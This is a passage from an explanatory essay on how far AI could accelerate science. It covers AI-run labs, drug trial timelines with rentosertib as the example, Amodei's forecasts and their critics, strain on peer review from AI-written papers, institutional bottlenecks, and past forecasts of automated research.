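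Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might bypass robots by inventing small machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but expects it would take decades. Either way, the AI would first need laboratories to develop these machines.

Cotra and Lee both accept that AI could run a society with human workers long before it could do without people. Those workers would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them. Cotra suggests that a few thousand workers might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people because mines, cables and pipes are so spread out.

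A laboratory could work the same way with far fewer people, employing no human researchers, only technicians who follow instructions. A milder version already exists. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes Robin, an AI system that proposed a treatment strategy for an eye disease, analysed the results of people's experiments and suggested what they should test next. Those people were still scientists, who had chosen the disease and decided what the results meant.

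If AI also took over those decisions, demand for skilled manual work could grow. *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (2026) describes a system in which people move samples and start instruments. This work takes less than 10% of the time needed to test 48 catalysts, so one technician could run about ten such systems if someone paid for the equipment. The technician would need less scientific training than today's researchers, but would still have to notice changes in the lab, such as a light that had moved.

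## New drugs and the time that clinical trials take

A laboratory can get faster results by buying more robots, but a new drug also has to be tested in people, who may take years to get better or worse. The best-known forecast that AI will transform medicine anyway is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

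### A tenfold speed-up in biology

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These AIs would do everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and running experiments by controlling robots or telling people what to do. This assumes AI above human level.

He asks how much each task would gain from more intelligence, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". A biologist who is waiting for cells to grow gains little from a cleverer colleague. Animal experiments can take months, and studies of people can take decades. Good data are also scarce. A survey of the proteins in a tissue may not reveal which cells they came from. The body is so complex that biologists struggle to predict what changing one part of it will do. Clinical trials add bureaucracy, some of which he considers unnecessary. The laws of physics are fixed, but he expects AI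 to find ways around the other limits over time, for instance by developing tests on cells that replace experiments on animals.

He bases his tenfold estimate on the view that about one major new tool or technique a year, such as CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes.

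That argument benefits from hindsight, because biologists also knew of many other bacterial oddities that never became useful tools. A large number of AI researchers could investigate all of them, but they would need laboratory time to find out which ones work. Amodei partly allows for this. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and build on the results however clever they are.

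### From a molecule to a medicine

To develop a drug, researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and find a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals, and then in people, normally in three phases of trials.

| Step | What happens | What more AI researchers could change |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target and design a molecule | Most of the thinking and design, but not the time experiments take |
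| Animal tests | Researchers look for benefits and poisonous effects | Planning and analysis |
| Phase I | A few people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that doctors can check its safety and dose | Planning, analysis and paperwork |
| Phase II | Patients take the drug, giving the first evidence that it works | Choice of patients and dose, but not how long the disease takes to respond |
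| Phase III | A larger trial compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment | Choice of hospitals and matching of patients, but not how long doctors must observe them |
| Approval | Regulators review the evidence | The company's documents, but not the rules |
| Manufacture | Factories make and test the drug | Document checks and process design |

The一whole process takes about 12 years and has an 8% success rate, according to the head of the drug company Novartis, quoted in The Decoder. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) gives a success rate of about 10% for drugs that enter trials and 57.8% for those that reach Phase III. These figures imply that only about 17% of drugs get through the other stages, so most failures come before Phase III.

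If AI could predict perfectly which drugs would work, a company would need to start trials of only one drug for each approval instead of ten. The reduction would be much smaller in Phase III, where the number of trials for each approved drug would fall from about 1.7 to one. Because Phase III trials are usually the largest, perfect prediction would cut the cost of trials by a smaller percentage than the number of drugs tested.

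### One drug, with and without instant discovery

Rentosertib is the first drug from generative AI to reach Phase III, according to its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026). It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used its software to select the target, a protein called TNIK, and to help design the molecule.

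The dates of the earlier stages below come from *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, on the unofficial website Rentosertib Tracker. The first patient in Phase III took the drug in September 2026. The table's figure of three to four years for Phase III and approval together is an assumption that allows time to recruit 320 patients, treat each for a year and have regulators review the results.

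| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | Until 2021 | 18 |
| Phase I and preparation for Phase II | November 2021 – July 2023 | 20 |
| Phase IIa, an early Phase II trial | July 2023 – June 2024 | 11 |
| Gap before Phase III | June 2024 – September 2026 | 27 |
| Phase III and approval (assumed) | September 2026 – 2029 or 2030 | 36–48 |

The total is 9.3 to 10.3 years, excluding any gap between designing the molecule and starting Phase I. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that early discovery traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years and that its own projects average 12 to 18 months. The next table shows how long rentosertib would take if discovery were slower or faster and everything else stayed the same.

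| Discovery | Years from start to approval |
|---|---|
| Traditional | 10.3–12.8 |
| 18 months, as for rentosertib | 9.3–10.3 |
| Instant | 7.8–8.8 |
| Instant, with no gap before Phase III | 5.6–6.6 |

Instant discovery would make the project less than 1.2 times as fast. Eliminating the gap before Phase III would save more time than eliminating discovery.

Very little of the remaining time is spent waiting for the drug to act. Patients took it for 12 weeks in Phase IIa and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase III, about 15 months in all. The Phase IIa trial still lasted 11 months because it had to recruit 71 patients, about three at each of 22 hospitals. Between Phase IIa and Phase III, the company met regulators in several countries and ran a second small trial in the United States. AI could shorten some of this work, but hospitals, patients and regulators would also have to move faster.

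These delays matter a great deal to Amodei's forecast. Suppose AI immediately starts producing ten times as many good drugs a year, and hospitals can test them all. If trials and approval take eight years, patients get the usual number of new drugs each year for eight years and ten times as many for the next two. Over the decade, they get what would have taken 28 years at the usual rate. If trials and approval take one year, they get 91 years' worth. Shorter trials would also give researchers time to learn from a failed trial and try again.

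### Whether better drugs make trials shorter

Amodei thinks clinical trials could take about a year. In his view, trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so doctors need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. When a drug works very well, regulators can move faster. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks they could have done so in about two.

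Amodei discussed the subject again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Teslo criticises him for predicting in the interview that trials would take one year. In the transcript, it is Patel who supposes a year, though Amodei's essay gives the same figure for the whole process.

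Teslo objects that a trial's chance of success and its speed are separate matters. A hospital cannot recruit patients or ship refrigerated vials faster just because the company is confident in its drug. Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams seems to agree. According to Dataconomy, he said that AI can speed up data analysis and paperwork but cannot shorten clinical trials.

However, a drug that works much better can need a much smaller or shorter trial. Take a drug that prevents broken bones. Let p be the share of patients on the old treatment who break a bone during the trial, and q the share on the new drug. By the usual statistical standards, the trial needs about

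patients per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 2% of patients on the old treatment break a bone each year, so p is 6% after three years.

| Fractures the new drug prevents | Patients needed in a three-year trial | Time needed with 6,900 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6,900 | 3 years |
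| 50% | 1,500 | 8 months |
| 90% | 340 | 2 months |

The last column assumes that every patient starts on the same day and that the drug works immediately. Even so, the table supports Amodei. If AI finds drugs that work far better than today's, trials could shorten from years to months. If it only gets better at finding drugs as effective as today's, more trials will succeed but each will take as long as before, which is Teslo's point. She acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug is overwhelmingly effective, but doesn't consider this a general solution.

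Testing a drug's safety can still require a large trial. If half of 340 patients take the new drug and it causes a dangerous side effect in one patient in 1,000, there is an 84% chance that none of them will have it. A two-month trial will also miss any side effect that takes five years to appear. For a treatment for ageing, it may take decades to get evidence that people live longer, unless researchers find an earlier sign that it works.

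### When the science is good but nobody pays

Teslo's main example of a disease where better prediction hasn't been enough is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Drug tests on rats whose ovaries have been removed predict the human response unusually well. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

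She blames the cost of proving that a drug works. Fractures are rare, so a Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. At a success rate of 83.7%, a company spends about $600 million to $1.2 billion on such trials for each success. Perfectly predicting which trials would succeed would reduce that by only 16%. Rentosertib Tracker puts the cost of finding rentosertib at about $2.6 million, so finding drugs for free would hardly change whether an osteoporosis drug was worth testing.

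Investors may also be discouraged by cheap existing drugs, which new ones would have to compete with. But evidence from cancer research suggests that long trials do deter investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. US regulators usually accept early signs of benefit for blood cancers, but do so only about half the time for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner increases investment by 7% to 23%, partly because the company can sell it for longer before its patent expires.

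New drugs face economic obstacles besides trials. Gary Marcus cites the researcher Emilia Javorsky's example of new antibiotics, which doctors have to use sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant. This makes the drugs unprofitable however well they work. More AI researchers could find more antibiotics, but that wouldn't give companies a reason to sell them.

Teslo's other main argument is that AI needs data from trials to become good at designing drugs. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which often doesn't predict how drugs will work in people. Small early trials could supply better data because they show how a drug behaves in the human body and how the disease responds. Improving the AI would then require more trials, so it could improve no faster than those trials could be run.

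AlphaFold was trained on decades of measured protein structures, but Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that no similar archive exists for cancer. Much of the missing information would have to come from people as they age. Molecular problems are the easiest for AI to solve but the furthest removed from diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, which rarely have a single molecular cause.

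However, Teslo's cycle also suggests a way to gather data faster. If AI could learn a great deal from each early trial, hospitals would have a reason to run many more of them. They could run hundreds of small trials at once, so data could accumulate quickly even if each trial still took a long time.

### Earlier signs of success and faster approval

A surrogate measure is something doctors can observe early that predicts how patients will fare later. For osteoporosis, a bone density scan could replace years of waiting for fractures. AI can help find such measures by comparing data from many trials. But according to Teslo, researchers needed 12 years to get bone density through the official process for use in trials. The delay came from obstacles outside the science. Different companies held the data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit every competitor, and the regulatory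 process was long and unclear.

A drug might improve a surrogate measure without helping patients, for example by making bones denser but no less likely to break. Researchers therefore have to show that the measure predicts real benefits before they rely on it. For a new kind of drug, that may again require a long trial.

Regulators could also let early trials begin sooner. In the United States, a company usually has to submit an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a Phase I trial, and an ethics board also reviews the plan. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval. The company then notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian trials start about twice as fast. This evidence is informal, and the time is saved only at the start of the trial, but faster starts would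 help with the shortage of human data.

Amodei also wants reform. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval process would get "jammed up", and said that drugs with obvious benefits might not need all of today's rules. He was less worried that regulators in rich countries would block useful drugs, because companies stand to make so much money from them. He worried more about how long cures would take to reach people in poor countries. He noted that a polio vaccine has existed for decades, yet health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in remote parts of Africa.

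The head of Novartis thinks that AI could cut development from 12 years to seven or eight and double the success rate to 16%, The Decoder reports. On Insilico's figures, eliminating traditional discovery altogether would save at most about four years, so getting to seven would also require faster trials, faster approval or less time between stages. Doubling the success rate would mean starting trials of about six drugs for each approval instead of 12 or 13. Both changes would be very valuable, but seven or eight years is still much longer than Amodei's one-year process.

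### Results so far

Rentosertib's Phase IIa results were encouraging. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in those on the highest once-daily dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo, according to Insilico Medicine. But the 71 patients were split into four groups, so each average comes from only about 18 people.

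The new trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China, RT Magazine reports, and will measure how fast their lung capacity declines over a year. Measuring whether patients live longer would probably take more time or more people. *AI Meets IPF*, an article about rentosertib, mentions several late-trial failures of treatments for the disease over the past decade, but Citeline's *Boehringer Gets The First Phase III Hit In IPF For A Decade* reports a success for a different drug, nerandomilast. In its own Phase II trial, nerandomilast beat the placebo by about 87 millilitres of lung capacity at three months, compared with about 119 for rentosertib.

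If rentosertib succeeds, it will show that AI can help find a useful drug for a target that researchers had largely overlooked. But one success would be weak evidence that AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others. Even if they had an 80% chance of passing Phase III, that would be only 1.4 times the chance for an average drug. "It's too early to call it," Kauderer-Abrams said of AI-designed drugs in Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025). A year later, rentosertib's Phase III trial has just begun.

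There is already more evidence that AI speeds up the earlier steps. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude is at least as good as leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* described work with six drug developers and investors, most of it on drugs that no patient has yet taken.

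The Chinese journalist 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month, with little human help, for Divergence Labs, which is developing a food allergy treatment. Early screening found 20 that could strip an allergy-causing antibody from immune cells, and three did better than the existing standard drug. The article also reports that BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 versions of its molecules in ten weeks and made one bind more than ten times as strongly to its target. Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to plan trials, and one request produced a preliminary analysis that would normally take people days.

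Some of the largest time savings were in paperwork. At the drug company Enveda, Claude cut the time people spent reviewing 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents by 89% (also reported in Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). It found all 11 problems human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. Enveda's manufacturing chemists had spent up to 75% of their time on documents. If AI sped up all of that document work by the same amount, a chemist who had spent 75% of their time on it could do about three times as much work in total. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours instead of the usual three months. That would bring a drug to patients three months sooner only if all the remaining work was waiting for the document.

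These savings may reduce the number of researchers a company needs long before patients get new drugs much faster. AI could choose the drug's target, design the trial and analyse the results, although the trial would still need human patients. Doctors would still need to recruit and examine those patients, and ethics committees and regulators would have to decide which risks are acceptable, so slow trials protect their jobs more than those of drug designers.

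Cody Tranbarger founded Mithril Medicine, which Anthropic has bought, and was the only person there. 龙 reports that he used Claude to coordinate work at 11 outside laboratories, and took a treatment for a rare childhood muscle disease from an idea to promising early results in mice in less than 18 months. Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest. If trials and approval then took eight to nine years, as roughly estimated for rentosertib, the treatment would reach patients in late 2036 or 2037 at the earliest.

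## Grants, peer review and trust in findings made by AI

Most research findings never go before a drug regulator, but they still have to convince other researchers. They usually go through peer review, in which experts read a paper and advise whether to publish it. In 2025 a team submitted papers for peer review that were written by the AI Scientist, a system that turns a broad topic into a finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers.

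The system first builds a list of ideas, each with a plan for testing it, and discards any that closely resemble published work. It then writes a rough program to test one idea, tunes the settings and runs the main experiments. Next, it removes parts of the method to see which matter. At each stage it tries many versions and builds on the best. It writes the paper section by section from its notes and graphs, searching for references as it goes. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision.

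The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. One AI paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned, because scientists had not yet agreed on standards for such papers.

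The workshop had a fairly low bar, accepting 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. It also invited reports of ideas that had not worked, and the successful paper was one of these. The team's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

People had also picked the most promising work at each stage, although they did not edit it. Lu and colleagues say the system would have produced the same three papers without this help, along with many others. Somebody would still have had to find the good ones. The models behind the system were much weaker than today's, and the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models. So the number of AI papers may now be a bigger problem than their quality.

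### More papers than people can review

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on the website arXiv before peer review. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the latest month's papers led to almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators.

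In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit doesn't apply to co-authors, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month.

Conferences have the same problem. ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, according to Hiemstra (2026), who shared a post saying this was more than in all its previous years combined. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026 and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. The AAAI submissions had 75,000 authors, so at three reviews per paper, each author would need to write just over one review. If AI let the same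 authors produce ten times as many papers, each would need to write almost 12.

Some journals have already run out of reviewers. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes submitting a bioinformatics paper to a journal that rejected it without review for this reason. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

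Carelessness adds to reviewers' work. The Next Web reports a study that found an invented reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 30 papers with results left blank or described as placeholders. Shah cautions that this does not prove that AI wrote the papers or that anyone meant to deceive.

Polished writing no longer helps reviewers spot the better papers. Requarth (2026), in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, cites a study of more than two million preprints. It found that complex writing used to be associated with a higher chance of publication, but is associated with a lower chance in papers written with AI.

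A paper contributes to progress only if someone checks the result and other researchers believe it enough to build on it. A funder also has to pay for the next step, and someone has to answer for mistakes. Cheap AI researchers produce more papers without necessarily making any of this easier.

### The production-progress paradox

In July 2025, before most of this growth, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could widen an existing gap between the production of papers and scientific progress. Annual publications grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress seems to have stayed level or slowed, which they call the "production-progress paradox". Progress is hard to measure, so they rely on several imperfect indicators.

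| Indicator | Finding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that later authors cite without citing the work they built on | A falling share of papers | Citation habits have changed, and AlphaFold does not count as a breakthrough |
| Different phrases in papers' titles | Growth stopped in the early 2000s | New terms are only a rough sign of new ideas |
| Scientists' ratings of Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s | Later discoveries were about as important as earlier ones | Ratings are subjective and stop at the 1980s |
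| Share of Nobel-winning work published in the previous 20 years | Fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015 | Recognition may simply take longer |

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen, which Fort and colleagues dispute. If the paradox is real, the value of adding AI researchers depends on its cause. If good ideas are getting harder to find, more AI researchers would help to find them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is the main cause, because new fields keep opening up with easy problems. They suspect that overproduction itself slows science. Researchers can read only so many papers, so when there are too many they stick to famous ones, and unusual ideas go unnoticed. Universities make this worse by rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish. If they are right, adding AI researchers would produce more papers without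 speeding up science.

Requarth cites a study of 41 million papers that partly supports them. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5% and researchers engaged 22% less with one another's work. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* notes that the career benefits are only correlated with AI use, so ambitious scientists may be more likely to use AI. A 5% narrower range is a small loss beside three times as many papers, unless the neglected topics would have produced the breakthroughs.

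Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that mistakes in scientific software can go unnoticed for years, because reviewers rarely look at the code and no customers complain. Flawed uses of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI. Their other worry is that accurate predictions can keep a wrong theory in use. One AI model learned to predict orbits very well from ten million examples without learning the law of gravity.

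Their essay fits their wider view of AI as a "normal technology". In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built with it, and early use of those products from later adaptation. Companies that care about their reputation are slow to use AI for important tasks, however fast the technology improves, so it spreads only as fast as institutions adapt. In science, by contrast, researchers adopt AI quickly because it helps their careers, while the institutions that check their work change slowly.

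A commenter on a forum copy of the essay objects that it concerns the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it criticises were talking about much more capable future systems. The proofs of 2026 show how much AI can improve in a year. But they came in the field where checking takes the least effort, so they do little to ease the worry about fields where checking is slow.

### Waiting for money and permission

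Ran Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the slowest parts of biomedical research are mostly physical, institutional and human. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months, and recruiting participants for a clinical study can take years. Researchers also need approval for work on people, animals or dangerous microbes, and universities negotiate over who may use data and samples. He argues from Amdahl's law that faster reading and thinking would save little time.

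The table applies his argument to a made-up study of patients. The 15 months for a grant is the middle of his range, and the other times in the first column are assumptions. The last column adds two reforms he suggests, funding within four weeks and publication within two weeks. Its one-month approval time is also an assumption.

| Step | Now (months) | Instant thinking | Instant thinking and faster institutions |
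|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and planning | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Getting a grant | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Approvals and contracts | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Recruiting and observing patients | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Analysis and writing | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Peer review and publication | 12 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Total | 66 | 57 | 26.5 |

If thinking took no time, the study would run about 1.2 times as fast. If institutions were also faster, it would run 2.5 times as fast, and the part involving patients would take up 91% of the remaining time.

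A laboratory can run several studies at once, so delays need not limit how many it completes, but funding does. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, funds about 19% of applications, according to Requarth. If AI helped scientists submit three times as many, the same budget would fund only about 6% of them, and assessors would have three times as much to read.

But much institutional work is paperwork that AI could do. Requarth cites an estimate that US scientists spend 45% of their time on administration. If AI took over all of it, they would have 1.8 times as much time for research. This would free up human researchers as well as copies, although they might spend some of that time writing more grant applications.

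### Persuading other scientists

Scientists have sometimes taken decades to accept correct findings. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when new evidence from the sea floor helped convince them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the earlier dispute over whether the planets go round the Earth or the Sun. Both models predicted the planets' positions about equally well, and astronomers accepted the Sun-centred one because it was much simpler.

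These cases suggest that a claim becomes part of science when its supporters persuade other experts by answering objections and showing why the new idea explains more than the old one. Agreement among a million copies of an AI would add little to the case for a claim, since copies can share blind spots. Hosseini (2026) argues in *Does science need autonomous AI?* that if nobody can see how an AI reached a result, people will find the result hard to evaluate or trust, and those reporting it may say too little about its uncertainties.

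But weak persuasion was only part of the reason for the delay in Wegener's case. He also had no convincing explanation of what moved the continents, and the ocean surveys that later helped his case had not yet taken place. AI might have suggested a mechanism or planned the surveys sooner. It could also answer a sceptic's objections in minutes, whereas scientists often wait for the next paper or conference.

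Reputation matters less when a claim is easy to check. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, mentions a January 2026 report that amateurs using AI had stunned mathematicians by making progress on long-standing problems. An amateur with a new theory of ageing would have a much harder time, because other researchers would first have to decide whether the theory was worth testing, which might take years.

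### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI produces too many papers for people to review, AI could review them too. Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer's decisions on 2025 papers with those of a conference. The automated reviewer rejected 17% of the papers the conference accepted and accepted 52% of those it rejected. In an earlier experiment, human reviewers rejected 52% of the papers other reviewers accepted and accepted 17% of those the others rejected. Averaged over the two kinds of paper, AI and human reviewers each matched the decisions they were compared with about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

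The next table applies these rates to 1,000 submissions. "Strong" papers are those that deserve acceptance, assuming that the original decisions were right.

| Strong papers submitted | People accept | AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 144 strong, 119 weak | 249 strong, 364 weak |
| 50 | 24 strong, 162 weak | 42 strong, 494 weak |

The AI accepts more of the strong papers than human reviewers do, but also far more of the weak ones. A developer could make it stricter, but it would then reject more strong papers. When only 50 submissions are strong, most accepted papers are weak whether the AI or people review them. A flood of weak papers could therefore undermine peer review even if there were enough human reviewers, unless the weak papers had obvious faults.

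Limited AI help seems to change decisions very little. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, organisers randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to rules that allowed some assistance. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports almost no effect on scores or decisions. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, so the two groups differed less than the organisers intended. The experiment also didn't test replacing human reviewers altogether.

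AI may be more useful for finding errors before submission. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback, which conferences do not use in their decisions. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of ICML authors who had tried it. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said they had run new experiments because of it. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, but it would be valuable even if the true rates were much lower.

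Unlike these authors, who wanted to find their mistakes, some authors try to hide theirs from reviewers, and Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports that AI tools handle this badly. If everyone uses the same AI reviewer, an author can also run it privately and revise the paper until it passes. *The Industrialization of Research* also warns that the AI systems producing results and those checking them may share biases.

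Outside mathematics, new data are a better safeguard than another opinion. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* suggests letting AI explore a public dataset and then testing its conclusions on a private one. Suppose 1,000 agents each test a different false idea, at the common standard of a 5% chance of a false positive. About 50 will seem to find something. If researchers retest those 50 on the private data, only two or three will pass. This would also catch errors shared by every copy, provided the private data did not have the same flaw as the public data.

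AI could also earn trust through its track record, as scientific instruments do. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions without following every step of its calculations, because they have compared many predictions with measurements. If 300 randomly chosen findings from an AI system all held up, its error rate on similar work would probably be below 1%. But building such a record takes time, and AI models, unlike thermometers, may change in the meantime. If each replication took a year and the developer replaced the model every few months, the record would always describe an old model.

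### Going round the slow institutions

A company can avoid many of these delays. Blekhman describes Capable, a startup that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform. The company also built its own animal facility, had its experiments approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. It is also evidence that a well-funded, strongly motivated organisation can reduce institutional delays without waiting for universities to reform.

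Companies can also pay for their own research and act on the results before anyone else has reviewed them. An AI company that finds a better training method can use it the same day. The company has a strong reason to check the method first, because a bad one would make its next model worse. Governments can skip grant competitions too, by paying directly for a programme they consider urgent.

In-house research works best when the organisation that makes a discovery also finds out whether it works. A company testing a new battery will soon learn if it fails. But a company that claims its product is safe for children may profit for years before anyone proves otherwise, so outsiders will want independent evidence. If companies keep their results secret, other researchers may also spend money rediscovering them.

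### Habits that could change and duties that may remain

Much of the present system is habit. A grant doesn't have to take 15 months, and a finding doesn't have to be published as a ten-page paper that three unpaid volunteers have read. Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) describes one proposed reform. Turner hopes the flood of papers will force universities to stop judging researchers by citation counts. Narayanan and Kapoor think promotion might depend only on work that is hard to automate, such as new theories. That would encourage human researchers to do different work, but only until AI could do it too.

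People will keep the job of checking research only as long as they do it better than AI or readers trust them more. According to The Transmitter, AI may eventually become more rigorous than human reviewers, since it has time to examine all the data and code. Hosseini would prefer to have AI check human research than to have people check AI research. This would keep people central to science, but it would forgo most of the extra research that copies of an AI could do.

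Accountability is harder to hand over to AI. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as saying that authors are responsible for any errors AI introduces into their work. ArXiv can suspend them for a year if they clearly haven't checked it. Evidence of this includes references to papers that do not exist (CERN Courier, 2026). Suspending a copy of an AI would achieve nothing, because its user could start another, so someone who can lose money, a job or a reputation has to be responsible for the work.

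The responsible party could be a company, which would not need a human researcher to sign every finding. If the company had to pay for the harm its errors caused, it would have a reason to use whichever checkers made the fewest mistakes, human or not. Requiring a person to take responsibility restricts copying much more. If one person had to submit the work of all twenty million AI researchers in the earlier estimate, arXiv's current limit would allow 24 papers a year in total.

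Decisions about what research is for also belong to people, at least in a democracy. An AI could estimate how many lives a cancer programme and a malaria programme would each save, but taxpayers and their representatives would still have to decide how to divide the money. Volunteers for a risky trial also have to give their own consent. Few of the people making these decisions need to be researchers.

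Even a few human overseers would need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument. Verma notes that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of today's peer review. Reading flawed papers is part of how they learn to judge research. If AI takes over both the reviewing and the junior research jobs, universities will have to find another way to train the people who oversee it.

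## Forecasts of automated research and how they have fared

How long universities have to adapt depends on when AI can do research without people. Forecasts of that date differ by decades, sometimes within a single survey.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when machines would do various kinds of work better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. Different respondents answered the two questions, and people seem to imagine something harder when they think about a whole job. Respondents to the surveys also gave estimates for the job of AI researcher, which were again decades later than the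 date for every task.

The dates were inconsistent, and they also changed between surveys. A year earlier, the same survey's forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060, 13 years later than the new forecast. Some older forecasts were far too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work AI might automate. Most expected programming to be automated first. That forecast has held up well, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code while people still set the company's research priorities.

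### The chance of a threefold acceleration

Predicting when research will be automated is different from predicting how much faster progress would then become. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about the speed of progress. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, termed experts in the study, and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

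Participants forecast effective compute, which combines gains in computing power and algorithms in one figure. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

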